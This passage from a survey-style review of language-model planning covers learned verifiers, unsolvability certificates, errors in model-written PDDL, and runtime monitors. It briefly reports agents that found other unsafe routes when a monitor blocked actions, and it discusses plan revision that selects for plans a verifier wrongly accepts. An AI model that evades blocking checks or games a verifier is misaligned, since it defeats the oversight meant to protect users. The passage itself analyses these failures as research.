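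Another option is to train a separate network as the verifier. *Learning and Leveraging Verifiers to Improve Planning Capabilities of Pre-trained Language Models* (Arora and Kambhampati, 2023) did this with GPT-2, a small early language model. One copy wrote a Blocksworld plan step by step, giving each action and the state it led to. Another copy learned to judge whether each action was applicable, using actions from valid plans as good examples and randomly picked actions as bad ones. If the verifier rejected an action, the planner started again, up to 25 times.

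The verifier raised the share of tasks solved from 37.5% to 65.5%. The share that ended in a plan with an illegal action fell from 52.5% to 5%, and on the remaining tasks the system returned no plan. This is a large improvement from training data that is easy to produce. But the planner wrote the states that the verifier read, so a mistake in a state could make an illegal action look legal. Arora and Kambhampati warn that their verifier can both accept illegal actions and reject legal ones.

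*GNNVerifier* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent system for checking plans that chain together software tools, such as one that downloads a video, extracts the sound and transcribes it. It represents the plan as a graph and uses a neural network to score it and mark suspicious steps and connections. A language model then repairs the marked parts. The team trained the network on correct plans into which they had introduced errors, for example by swapping a tool or deleting a step.

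GNNVerifier raised GPT-4o's planning accuracy on all four datasets, for example from 34.2% to 43.8% on one and from 72.8% to 78.8% on another. Asking GPT-4o to refine its own plans lowered accuracy on all four. Accuracy here means exact agreement with a reference plan, so a different but workable plan counts as wrong.

A poor verifier can be worse than none. With a stronger planner, accuracy was 41.2% without any verifier, but 33.0% when the graph network was replaced with a simpler one that ignores the connections between steps. *Verify2Act* (2026) reports a similar problem with robots. With one learned model of the robot's surroundings, plans that passed verification succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 67% for plans carried out without verification. The quality of the learned model makes a great difference. A better model ranked a correct plan first in 97.6% of 42 test scenes, compared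 with 71.4% for the weaker one.

A trained verifier can't guarantee that a plan is valid, because its error rate is an average over plans like those in its test set, and a new planner may make different mistakes. Having a model revise a plan until the verifier accepts it also changes which plans the verifier checks. This process selects for any plan that passes, including invalid plans that the verifier wrongly accepts. A sound verifier avoids this problem because it accepts only valid plans.

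### Training on VAL's verdict

Developers can also train a model on a verifier's verdicts, as Qu and colleagues did for Trip.com. *ProtoReasoning* (2025) does the same, and counts a plan as correct if VAL accepts it instead of comparing it with a single stored answer. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* tests how far the benefit extends.

The study used Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, and ten domains from the 2023 planning competition. The model first learned from plans written by a classical planner, going through the training set once, which brought it to 51.9% valid plans. It then wrote several plans for each task, and VAL's verdict determined the reward:

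| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Valid plan | +1.0 |
| Executable plan that misses the goal | +0.1 |
| Malformed plan | 0 |
| Plan with an unmet precondition | −0.1 |

After this training, 78.1% of its plans for new tasks in the same ten domains were valid. Training only on the classical planner's plans, with three passes through the data, gave 82.9%. The reward's effect varied widely by domain. Compared with three passes of imitation in the same compact notation, training with the reward raised the score from 4% to 92% in Blocksworld but lowered it from 62% to 14% in Parking.

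In two domains absent from the training data, the model solved none of 500 tasks, with or without VAL's rewards. Its plans were well formed and rarely violated preconditions, but they looped or wandered without reaching the goal. The model had apparently learned something general about legal actions, but not how to choose useful ones. A larger model trained on more domains might do better. But even in the training domains, more than a fifth of the plans were invalid.

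### What would settle the question

The value of a checker depends mainly on how often it accepts an invalid plan, so overall accuracy is the wrong measure. The hardest cases for a model are probably long plans with a single error, domains with unfamiliar names, and plans that another model has already revised in response to its criticism. A useful test would report the false acceptance rate separately for each, and it would have to be large. To show with 95% confidence that a checker wrongly accepts fewer than one invalid plan in 1,900, researchers would need to test it on about 5,700 invalid plans and find that it rejects them all.

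Even that result would show a low error rate, not soundness. It would also have little practical value for tasks with a PDDL description, because VAL can check a plan in under a second. Miró López-Feliu and colleagues therefore advise developers to use validators to block inapplicable actions, which were the most common cause of failure in their tests.

Whether a language model can check plans itself matters most for tasks that have no formal description, where the alternative is a set of critics that a person or a model has to write. TravelPlanner would suit a direct comparison of the two methods, because its scoring program can identify mistakes made by either. Researchers could have a current reasoning model and a set of model-written critics check the same plans, without showing either the scoring program, and count how many invalid plans each accepts.

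## Whether a system can tell that no plan exists

Even a perfect verifier can check only the plans it receives. If a task has no valid plan, the verifier correctly rejects every proposal, but no number of rejections can show whether the task is impossible or the model is bad at it. A loop that generates and tests plans must then run forever or stop without an answer.

Sometimes the user hopes that no plan exists. Valmeekam and colleagues give the example of network security, where an analyst may want to show that no sequence of actions lets an attacker in. A long list of failed attacks would be weak evidence of that.

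### Finding a plan and deciding whether one exists

Completeness concerns only solvable tasks, so a program that proposes every sequence of actions is complete even though it never stops on an unsolvable task. To decide whether a task is solvable, a planner must also stop on every unsolvable task and report that no plan exists.

VAL would detect an invalid plan from such a planner, but not a false claim that no plan exists. The first planning competition for unsolvable tasks, held in 2016, discouraged guessing by disqualifying a planner from a whole domain if it called a solvable task unsolvable (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2017, *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*). Such a rule helps only when somebody already knows whether the task is solvable.

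Breadth-first search can decide whether any task with finitely many states is solvable, as long as the successor function and the goal test are complete. If the queue empties before the search reaches a goal, no plan exists. Sampling plans from a language model provides no comparable way to show that every possibility has been ruled out, so a system that runs out of time or tries should answer "I don't know" rather than "no plan exists". Even LeanPlan, despite its proofs, reports only that it found no plan when it fails.

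### A certificate of unsolvability

A planner that finds a plan has also produced the evidence for its claim, since anyone can carry out the actions and see where they lead. Eriksson (2019) points out that there was long no principled way to check the opposite claim. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert supplied one in their 2017 paper. Their certificate is a set of states with three properties:

1. It contains the initial state.
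2. It contains no goal state.
3. No action leads out of it. If an action is applicable in a state in the set, the resulting state is also in the set.

A sequence of actions that starts inside such a set never leaves it, so it never reaches a goal. Conversely, every unsolvable task has a certificate, because the set of all its reachable states has the three properties. Every task therefore has either a valid plan or a certificate, but not both.

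A small example comes from Gripper, a domain in which a robot with two grippers carries balls between rooms. Miró López-Feliu and colleagues use a version with three actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| move(x, y) | at-robot(x), not locked(y) | at-robot(y) | at-robot(x) |
| pick(b, x, g) | at-robot(x), at(b, x), free(g) | carry(b, g) | at(b, x), free(g) |
| drop(b, x, g) | at-robot(x), carry(b, g) | at(b, x), free(g) | carry(b, g) |

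Suppose the robot and one ball are in room A, and the goal is to have the ball in room B. At the start neither gripper is free, but neither holds a ball, as if both were jammed. The certificate is the set of all states in which these five facts are false:

free(left), free(right), carry(ball, left), carry(ball, right), at(ball, B).

All five facts are false at the start, and the goal needs the last one to be true, so the first two properties hold. The third also holds, because moving changes only the robot's position and the other two actions are never applicable. Picking up the ball requires a free gripper, and dropping it requires a gripper that carries it, so none of the five facts can become true.

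A program can find this certificate by ignoring everything that actions delete, the same simplification that misleads LAMA in Spanner. It starts with the initial facts and keeps adding whatever the applicable actions add, which here is only at-robot(B). The five facts that never appear make up the certificate. Ignoring deletes can only make a task easier, so a goal that can't be reached this way can't be reached in the original task either.

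The certificate includes some impossible states, such as one with the robot in both rooms at once. Including them does no harm, and often makes the set much easier to describe than the exact set of reachable states. Suppose instead that the grippers work and the robot can move 20 balls around ten open rooms, but the goal is to put ball 1 in an eleventh room, L, which is locked. There are about 9 × 10²¹ reachable states, far too many for breadth-first search. But a certificate needs only three conditions: L is locked, the robot is not in L, and ball 1 is not in L. No action unlocks a room, so the robot can't enter L, and it can drop a ball only in the room where it stands.

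Other tasks need conditions on pairs of facts. For example, blocks A and B might start on a table, with the goal of having A on B and B on A. Each half of the goal is achievable alone, so ignoring deletes reveals no problem. The certificate has to rule out on(A, B) and on(B, A) both being true. Stacking A on B while B is already on A would break this condition, so the certificate must also rule out holding A while B is on top of it. That could happen only if A were clear with B on top of it, or if the hand held both blocks, so the certificate rules these out as well. The process ends after eight such pairs, because no action can break one of the conditions unless another is already broken. Eriksson and colleagues show that planners can produce such certificates from heuristics that track combinations of facts.

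### What certificates cost

If the certificate describes its set of states in a suitable logical form, a program can check the three properties in time polynomial in the size of the certificate. But the certificate can be enormous. Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, and if every unsolvable task had a short certificate that was easy to check, PSPACE would be no larger than NP, which almost nobody believes. Plans for solvable tasks can be enormous too, for the same reason.

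Eriksson and colleagues modified Fast Downward to write certificates and tested it on 702 unsolvable tasks. They used two heuristics, one that ignores deletes and one, called merge-and-shrink, that works on a compressed version of the task. The planner had 30 minutes per task, and the program that checked the certificates had four hours:

| Heuristic | Tasks proved unsolvable | With a certificate | Certificate verified |
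|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring deletes | 212 | 136 | 123 |
| Merge-and-shrink | 223 | 191 | 155 |

The first column comes from the unmodified planner. A user who required a verified certificate would therefore have lost 42% of the results with the first heuristic and 30% with the second. Both programs were unoptimised first versions, but checking that no plan exists clearly takes much more computation than checking a plan.

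The checker can also have bugs. In *Formalizing Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning in Lean 4*, Nicodemus (2026) presents a checker built in Lean so that it could be proved correct, and reports a bug in Helve, an earlier checker. Nicodemus argues that verifying the checker is more practical than verifying the planner, because planners are complicated, change often and run slower when rewritten in a proof assistant.

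The same idea can prove that a plan is optimal. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) uses conditions on the state and the cost so far to certify that no plan costs less than a given bound. A plan whose cost equals that bound is therefore optimal, even if the planner that found it has bugs.

A program can check a certificate that no plan exists, but the certificate doesn't show a user what to change. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) look for minimal sets of goals that can't all be achieved together. In their example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but dinner and the match both take up the evening. Dropping either makes the rest possible. Planning algorithms find the conflict, and language models only translate the parent's question and the answer. The finding that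 the goals conflict therefore doesn't depend on a language model's judgement, although if a model mistranslates the question, the algorithms could correctly answer a different one.

### How often older models noticed

Before 2024, language models almost never recognised an unsolvable planning task. OpenAI presented o1 as an improvement in this respect, so Valmeekam and colleagues tested o1-preview on 100 small Blocksworld tasks that they had made impossible by adding one more requirement to the goal. They also tested it on a version with random names, and counted how often it called solvable tasks impossible:

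| Answer | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable task: "no plan exists" | 27% | 16% |
| Unsolvable task: an empty plan | 19% | 5% |
| Unsolvable task: a full plan, necessarily invalid | 54% | 79% |
| Solvable task: "no plan exists" | 0% | 11.5% |

With random names, if one task in ten were unsolvable, only about 13% of the model's claims that no plan exists would be correct.

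An October 2026 study by Miró López-Feliu and colleagues tests whether models can tell that no plan exists, using 50 tasks from five domains. Ten of the tasks are unsolvable. The team made these by slightly changing solvable ones, for example by removing the only truck in a city or asking for a circular tower. Four models attempted every task in nine setups (six ways of prompting and three kinds of agent), for a total of 1,800 attempts. The instructions explained how to declare a task unsolvable.

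The models labeled the task unsolvable in 32 of the 360 attempts at unsolvable tasks, or 8.9%, and in only one of the 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks. Their "unsolvable" labels were therefore nearly always correct, unlike those of o1-preview with random names.

Even 8.9% overstates the models' general ability to recognise unsolvable tasks. When they wrote complete plans, they recognised the task with the two unusable grippers in 13 of 24 attempts, but the other nine tasks in only 9 of 216. They never recognised an unsolvable Blocksworld task in this setting. The unusable grippers may be easier to notice because the robot can't do anything useful, whereas a circular tower looks like an ordinary goal until someone considers both halves together.

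Adding a critic didn't help. A second call to the same model reviewed each action before the agent took it, but none of the 40 attempts at unsolvable tasks ended with a correct claim that no plan existed. As with generating and testing, the critic could reject one proposal after another, but the system still had to conclude that no proposal would work.

Miró López-Feliu and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each. They chose models that don't reason at length because they wanted to test prompting methods that other researchers had designed for such models. Their results are therefore good evidence about those methods, but not about what the best models can do now.

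### Reasoning models

Models that reason at length do much better, at least on puzzles. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) used programs to generate puzzles and prove which had solutions. The table gives the percentage of solvable puzzles that each model solved, followed by the percentage of unsolvable ones it recognised as unsolvable. A Hamiltonian path is a route through a network that visits every point exactly once.

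| Puzzle | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.1, low reasoning | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mazes | 98 / 98 | 86 / 94 | 96 / 91 |
| Hamiltonian path | 84 / 96 | 50 / 86 | 100 / 90 |
| 24 Game | 98 / 77.5 | 14 / 50 | 94 / 94 |

The maze results are very different from o1-preview's 27%. The team made mazes unsolvable by blocking a square that every route had to cross, so the model had to establish that all the routes fail. But these mazes are small enough that a model that reasons at length can check every route in its text.

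In the 8-puzzle, where the player slides eight numbered tiles around a 3 × 3 frame, the models recognised 79% to 98% of the unsolvable puzzles but solved fewer than 44% of the solvable ones. Recognising an unsolvable puzzle can be easier because it only requires reading the tiles row by row, ignoring the gap, and counting the pairs that are in the wrong order. A sideways move doesn't change the order, and a vertical move carries one tile past exactly two others, so any change in the count is even and an odd count stays odd. The finished puzzle has a count of zero, so a puzzle with an odd count can't be solved. The arrangements with an odd count form a certificate in Eriksson and colleagues' sense. A model that has learned this well-known rule can apply it without search, whereas solving the puzzle can take up to 31 moves.

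A model could also get these results by answering "unsolvable" whenever it fails to find a solution, since it would then recognise most unsolvable puzzles and solve few solvable ones. A recognition rate therefore means little without the rate at which the model wrongly calls solvable puzzles unsolvable. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model in the same study, recognised 80% of the unsolvable hard mazes but solved none of the solvable ones, so it was probably not telling the two apart.

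Training can improve or weaken a model's ability to recognise unsolvable problems. When Peng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model only on solvable problems, the share it solved rose from 15.9% to 39.6%, but the share of unsolvable problems it recognised fell from 34.6% to 4.1%. They then included unsolvable problems, rewarded correct claims of unsolvability and penalised false ones. After the same amount of training, this model solved 40.1% and recognised 46.3%. Rewarding a model only for plans that VAL accepts could cause a similar decline in recognition, because the answer that no plan exists would never be rewarded.

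The picture is more mixed in everyday tasks. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, made 100 tasks for tool-using agents impossible in four ways, and measured how often each model refused them:

| What makes the task impossible | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory requirements | 80% | 65% | 72% | 78% |
| Missing information | 40% | 43% | 19% | 39% |
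| A missing tool | 75% | 65% | 16% | 30% |
| An image or video the model can't open | 89% | 16% | 53% | 64% |

A missing tool is the closest of the four to an unsolvable planning task, because removing a tool removes an action. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro detected missing tools far more often than GPT-4o, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected them less often. The models were about equally good at detecting contradictions, which they could find by reading the request carefully. These figures are less reliable than those for the puzzles, because another language model scored the answers and the tasks have no formal description from which to prove impossibility.

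The strongest planning results in this field don't show whether a system can recognize an unsolvable problem. Corrêa and colleagues compared frontier models with classical planners but gave no credit for correctly claiming that no plan exists.

### What would settle the question

A convincing test would give current reasoning models pairs of tasks that differ in one fact, such as whether a room is locked, with a valid plan for one and a verified certificate that the other is unsolvable. A model that merely gives up on hard tasks would then do equally badly on both. Models should be free to answer "I don't know", and the results should report correctly recognised unsolvable tasks separately from false claims of unsolvability. Some tasks should have an obstacle that emerges only after many steps, such as a Sokoban puzzle that no order of pushes can solve, because a contradiction in the goal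 tests careful reading more than planning.

Researchers could also ask the model for a certificate along with its claim that no plan exists. The five false facts in the Gripper task fit on one line, and a simple program could check them. A wrong certificate would fail the check, so the user could rely on a verified claim however unreliable the model was. This would extend LLM-Modulo to unsolvable tasks, with one verifier for plans and another for certificates. Every task has either a plan or a certificate, so the model would always have something to find, although on some tasks even the shortest plan or smallest certificate would be far too long to write down.

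## What a guarantee covers when the description of the task may be wrong

A verified certificate proves only that no plan exists in the PDDL description. If the description omits a door, the real robot may still be able to reach its goal. Similarly, a plan that VAL accepts is valid only for the description, and the Lean proofs cover only tasks that meet constraints somebody wrote. A description can differ from the world in two ways, which have different consequences.

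### Descriptions that allow too little or too much

Aineto and Scala (2024), in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, apply soundness and completeness to the description itself. An action model is the part of a description that gives every action's preconditions and effects. It determines a set of transitions (s, a, s′), each meaning that action a is possible in state s and leads to state s′. Let T(M) be the transitions of the written action model and T(W) those of the real world. The action model is

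- sound if T(M) ⊆ T(W), so that every transition in it is real;
- complete if T(M) ⊇ T(W), so that it contains every real transition.

If the initial state and goal are correct, a sound action model guarantees that every plan valid under the model works in reality, and a complete one guarantees that every plan that works in reality is valid under the model. AutoToS tests a successor function for soundness and completeness too, but against known successors instead of the real world.

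Suppose a van has to deliver a parcel across a toll bridge whose barrier opens only for vans with a toll tag. The van starts on the west side in the rain, without a tag, and can collect one from a nearby office. The table compares three descriptions of the crossing:

| Preconditions for crossing | Sound | Complete | Planner's answer | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| west side, tag | yes | yes | collect tag, cross, deliver | The parcel arrives |
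| west side, tag, dry road | yes | no | no plan exists | The van stays put, though three steps would have worked |
| west side | no | yes | cross, deliver | The barrier stays down |

The planner makes no mistake in any row. The overgenerous description in the last row also permits the three-step plan that works, but a planner that looks for short plans returns the two-step plan that fails.

Someone who wants a plan that works needs a sound action model, but a security analyst who wants to show that no attack exists needs a complete one, because an attacker could use a real step that the model omits. A certificate of unsolvability therefore applies to the real task only if the action model is complete.

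If the action model gives an action the wrong effect, planning usually loses both soundness and completeness, because the model then includes a transition that never happens and omits the one that does. A mistake in the initial state or the goal can also make the answer wrong, even if the action model is correct.

### How often model-written descriptions are right

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) showed that judging a generated PDDL file by whether a planner can solve it, as researchers mainly did before, can be misleading. Its benchmark pairs 145,918 problem files from Blocksworld, Gripper and a simplified Floortile with English descriptions. Its checking program turns the generated file and the correct one into graphs of objects and facts, and adds any goal facts that a file leaves implicit. It then tests whether renaming the objects can make the graphs identical,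 so it accepts different ways of writing the same task.

Of the files that GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% followed PDDL's syntax and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% described the right task. So in about 70% of cases, a planner would have found a valid plan for a different task. Training on the benchmark raised the share of files that described the right task to 34.2% for the best model, Gemma 2 27B.

These figures describe models released in 2024 and should be read with care even for those. Many errors came from adding object types to domains that have none, probably because other published versions of those domains do have them. Adding types is a much less serious error than putting a block in the wrong place, and accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored the types. Dantas and colleagues still rely on the range from 24.8% to 34.2% in their 2026 survey when they call specification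 the bottleneck.

A newer measurement comes from Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*. They gave GPT-4.1-mini a correct domain file and up to three attempts at each problem file. Their system accepted a file only if it fitted the domain, a planner solved it, VAL approved the plan, and a second call to the model judged the file faithful to the request. Afterwards they compared it with a reference file. The table gives the results with one worked example in the prompt:

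| Tasks | Accepted | Matches the reference | Accepted without matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetarium | 58% | 42% | 20% |
| AutoPlanBench: Blocksworld, Gripper, Floortile | 75% | 71% | 20% |
| AutoPlanBench: Depots, Logistics, Satellite | 48% | 65% | 2% |
| Tasks with numbers or durations | 73% | 7% | 67% |

A mismatch isn't always a mistake, because two files can encode the same task differently. This applies especially to the last row, where a match also requires the same quantity to optimise. But runs with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 showed the same pattern, with high acceptance and much more variable agreement with the reference.

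The system also rejected many correct files. Rosa and colleagues read 24 of the generated files and found 17 faithful. The second call to the model had accepted 12 of the 24, of which 9 were faithful, and rejected the other 12, of which 8 were faithful. In this small sample, the files it accepted were barely more likely to be faithful than the files it rejected. Its objections may also have made some files worse, since the share of files that matched the reference in Depots, Logistics and Satellite fell from 72% to 65% during the repairs.

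A language model that also writes the domain file has more chances to make errors. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) gives an example in which a language model invents two names, "tile-clear" and "tile-free", for the same fact. If one robot's move onto a tile deletes "tile-clear", but the next robot's move checks "tile-free", the description lets both robots stand on the same tile.

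A single error like this makes the whole action model unsound, so a description can be nearly right and still useless as a basis for guarantees. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) makes this point about repairing faulty domains, where a set of repairs can closely resemble the correct set and still fail some of the tests that define the problem.

### When a plan and its checker share a mistake

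A language model can also write the rules that a verifier enforces. In *As You Wish*, Zuzuárregui and Carpin (2026) study farm robots that carry out requests given in plain English. One of their test requests was to "take 2 CO2 readings of two trees next to each other". This could mean two readings of each tree, one of each, or two taken between them. If the same model writes both the plan and the rules and chooses the same meaning each time, the plan will pass even if the user meant something else, because the check establishes only that the model's two outputs agree.

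Suppose a language model misreads 10% of requests and makes no other mistakes. If the plan and the rules always share the misreading, 10% of the approved plans are for the wrong task. If the two readings were independent, and two wrong readings coincided one time in five, the share would be

(0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 0.25%.

Two outputs of the same model probably fall between these extremes. A useful remedy therefore has to add information that the first output lacked, from a person, another model or the world.

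### Asking people to check the rules

An expert can read the description before anyone uses it, as people who knew PDDL did for Guan and colleagues. More recently, *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for agents that use software tools, for instance to cancel airline bookings. A language model drafted formal rules from the airline's policy, and the researchers checked clause by clause that the rules covered the policy.

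The review took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced sets of 24, 33 and 41 rules. It was necessary, because the researchers corrected some drafted rules and added missing ones. A few hours is little time for an airline that will use the rules thousands of times. But users still have to trust the reviewers, and neither study measured how many errors the reviewers missed.

Most people can't read formal rules, and their requests may be too small to justify hiring an expert. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) lets users confirm the rules in English. GPT-4 extracts rules from the request and translates them into linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for statements such as "A happens before B". It then translates the formulas back into English, and the user ticks the correct rules or asks for a new version. Sliders set how strictly each rule applies. GPT-4 makes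 up to three attempts at a plan, and a model checker called PRISM tests the plan against the rules.

Twelve people who tried VeriPlan on scheduling, cooking and escorting hospital patients rated its plans and usefulness higher than those of GPT-4 alone. Without the step for confirming rules, five participants gave up after at most two attempts, because the system had got their rules wrong and they couldn't correct it. The study measured how good people thought the plans were, but didn't measure how many were valid.

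VeriPlan's users also have to trust GPT-4's translations in both directions. One of the study's own sample rules illustrates the danger. The English version states that nobody may cook the meatballs until the ingredients are mixed, and the formula is

G (¬brown U mix).

Here "U" means "until" and "G" means "at every moment". The formula would be right without the G, which restarts the condition at every moment. The cook may therefore brown the meatballs only while still mixing the ingredients, and PRISM would reject the normal recipe unless "mix" stays true after the mixing is over. A user who saw only the English sentence would readily approve it.

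The sliders also weaken the guarantee by letting users relax rules. VeriPlan may skip a relaxed rule in some checks, and it treats a plan that breaks the rule as valid but reports the violation. This suits a preference for morning meetings, but would be a poor way to treat a safety rule.

### Writing the specification independently

Zuzuárregui and Carpin remove the person and try to make the errors independent. One instance of Claude Sonnet 4 writes the robot's mission, and another writes an LTL formula for the same request without seeing the mission. A program then generates sequences of events that satisfy the formula, and GPT-5, from a different company, judges whether they fit the request. If GPT-5 approves, the model checker SPIN checks every possible course of the mission against the formula.

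If GPT-5 objects, the second instance rewrites the formula. If SPIN finds a violation, the first instance rewrites the mission. The two instances share only the number of tasks they found in the request, because even trivial shared information made their outputs less independent in earlier trials.

The team tried 14 requests five times each. The system produced a mission that was verified and met the user's intention in 63 of the 70 attempts:

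| Type of request | Successful attempts | Conflicts detected | Conflicts resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, such as "below 30°C" | 24 of 25 | 6 | 5 |
| Implicit, such as "low" | 19 of 25 | 10 | 5 |
| From farmers | 20 of 20 | 0 | 0 |

The ten resolved conflicts suggest that a second reading catches real mistakes. But the results don't separate the seven failures into missions the system rejected and missions it wrongly approved. A user needs to know how many were wrongly approved, because only those missions would reach the robot.

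One farmer asked for a row of seeds 300 feet long in a field measuring about 285 by 275 feet. Both instances of Claude had the field's dimensions, but the system still sent the robot beyond the boundary. A request to plant 300 feet, probably the same one, appears in the results with a 100% success rate. The mission and the formula matched each other and the farmer's request, but none of them correctly accounted for the field's boundary. Zuzuárregui and Carpin conclude that such systems also need rules that apply to every mission, such as staying inside the field.

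### Learning the rules from what happens

An action model can also come from observation. Aineto and Scala keep two versions of each precondition. The pessimistic version contains everything that was true every time the action succeeded. The optimistic version contains only what the failures have shown to be necessary. For the toll bridge, four attempts to cross from west to east are enough:

| Observed attempt | Pessimistic version | Optimistic version |
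|---|---|---|
| Succeeds from the west side, with a tag, on a dry road | west side, tag, dry road | nothing |
| Fails from the east side, with a tag, on a dry road | west side, tag, dry road | west side |
| Succeeds from the west side, with a tag, in the rain | west side, tag | west side |
| Fails from the west side, without a tag, on a dry road | west side, tag | west side, tag |

After two attempts, the pessimistic version is the overcautious description from the first table and the optimistic version is the overgenerous one. After four attempts, the two versions are identical, so both contain the true precondition.

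The algorithm learns effects in a similar way. Aineto and Scala prove that the pessimistic action model is always sound and the optimistic one always complete. Until the two agree, a planner can use both. Any plan it finds in the pessimistic model works, and if the optimistic model contains no plan, none exists. In all other cases, the planner can correctly report that the answer is unknown.

In tests on four standard domains, the optimistic model was often more accurate after a few observations and the pessimistic one after more. The pessimistic model needs only successes, while failures may be harder to collect in practice, since a robot has to attempt things that don't work.

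These guarantees assume that the observer sees every relevant fact without error. If nobody recorded toll tags, the van would sometimes succeed and sometimes fail in states that looked identical. No precondition would fit both observations, so the algorithm would detect that an assumption was false, but it couldn't repair the description.

*SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of contradiction to find the missing fact. A robot tries out its skills and records images. When the current description predicts that two attempts will succeed but one fails, a foundation model trained on text and images proposes a new predicate to explain the difference. The system keeps the predicate only if it also fits the other recorded attempts well enough.

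Yang and colleagues state the conditions under which planning with such a description is sound and complete, and use them to decide when a new predicate is needed. But the system also relies on the foundation model to determine from images whether each predicate holds. It tolerates occasional errors, but there is no proof that it has corrected them, so the robot's description still depends on how accurately the model interprets images.

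### Checking while the plan runs

Rules can also take effect during execution. In Soteria, an agent writes a plan in a small programming language. Dafny, a program verifier, checks that every tool call meets its preconditions, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the policy. For example, under the policy, the agent must confirm that the passenger hasn't flown any part of a booking before it cancels that booking. The agent can revise a rejected plan up to eight times. A monitor then checks each call again just before it runs and blocks any that would break a rule.

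Blocking unsafe actions may achieve little on its own. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of similar tasks in which a system blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. Soteria's plan gives a blocked agent a permitted route. Claude Opus 4.6 finished 52% of 50 airline tasks without breaking a rule when it worked alone, and 88% with Soteria. On tasks with files and documents, the rate rose only from 12% to 19%.

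None of the 207 tasks ended in a violation with any of the four language models that He and colleagues tested. This was due to the monitor, since GPT-5.4-mini still broke rules on 20% of the airline tasks when it had a verified plan but no monitor. The perfect score also follows almost automatically from the design, because the researchers counted violations of the same rules that the monitor enforces. A missing or misstated rule therefore couldn't lower the score.

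Soteria compares its description with the world at one point, after each call, when the monitor checks that the result matches the tool's description. Soteria's proofs assume that the tool works. If a booking it tried to cancel doesn't come back as cancelled, Soteria stops, but the call has already taken place.

Checks during execution also detect only one kind of error. They would expose the overgenerous description of the toll bridge as soon as the van reached the barrier, but they would miss the overcautious one because the van would never set out.

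### Is a relative guarantee worth having?

Supporters of formal descriptions argue that a description doesn't need to be perfect, because people can read it, test it and correct its mistakes. Katz and colleagues made the same argument for generated search code. A language model that plans directly can also be wrong about how the actions work, but there is no list of preconditions to inspect, and its next answer may contain a different mistake.

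Sceptics reply that the description is the hard part, and that a proof based on a wrong description is worse than no proof because it discourages people from looking further. Dantas and colleagues call this false assurance. They also note that most of the evidence in the field is thin, and give seven of their nine main findings the lowest rating for certainty.

The supporters' argument is much stronger for domain files than for problem files. A domain file can serve thousands of tasks, so a few hours of expert review add little work per task, and every failure helps improve the file. Each request needs a new problem file. Planetarium and the study by Rosa and colleagues found their errors in problem files, even though the language models had correct domain files. Checking a page of initial facts and goals is far easier than reading a 500-step plan, but for a three-step delivery, the user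 might as well read the plan.

### What would settle the question

Comparing a generated file with a reference file is an indirect test of whether the resulting plan works. Rosa and colleagues suggest testing whether a plan for the generated problem also solves the reference problem. A stronger test would run every plan in a simulator that the language model had not been exposed to. It would count failed plans and false claims that no plan exists separately, because failed plans come from descriptions that permit too much and false claims come from descriptions that permit too little. For comparison, a frontier model should plan the same tasks directly. If its plans failed no more often than the planner's, the formal description would have added little on those tasks.

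The wording of the requests matters too. Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that most of their English descriptions were already close to PDDL. Balyo and colleagues collected more realistic ones, over half of them from people who had never used PDDL and hadn't seen the domain files.

Researchers could compare the remedies by planting four kinds of error in correct descriptions: a missing precondition, an unnecessary one, a wrong effect and a misread goal. They could then test an expert, a VeriPlan user, an independently written specification, a learning algorithm and a runtime monitor, recording how many errors of each kind each one reveals and how much time and money it takes.

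## Whether completeness matters when time and memory run out

Even if a task is described correctly, a complete planner is certain to find a plan only if it has enough time and memory. Both are limited in practice, so researchers usually compare planners by coverage, the number of tasks each one solves within, say, 30 minutes and 8 GB. Breadth-first search, for example, is complete but has poor coverage on all but small tasks.

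An incomplete method can solve more tasks than a complete one because it skips work that the guarantee of completeness requires. A complete search has to store the alternatives it passed over in case it needs them later, and it examines many states that it never uses. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Query-Efficient Planning with Language Models* that this happens even with a perfect heuristic, because the search still evaluates every successor of each state on the path. If a plan has 1,000 steps and 50 actions are applicable at each one, the search makes 50,000 evaluations. A program that chooses one action directly at each step makes only 1,000 decisions, but a single wrong one may be impossible to undo.

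### LMPLAN

*Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (Chen, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) compares complete and incomplete methods in a planner called LMPLAN. For each domain, a language model writes two kinds of Python program. A value function is a heuristic, and a policy maps the current state to the next action.

The prompt contains the domain file, two small tasks and a worked example from Gripper. The team asked three models (DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Gemini Flash) for ten programs of each kind per domain. They kept the programs that scored best on ten training tasks, where faster solutions received higher scores.

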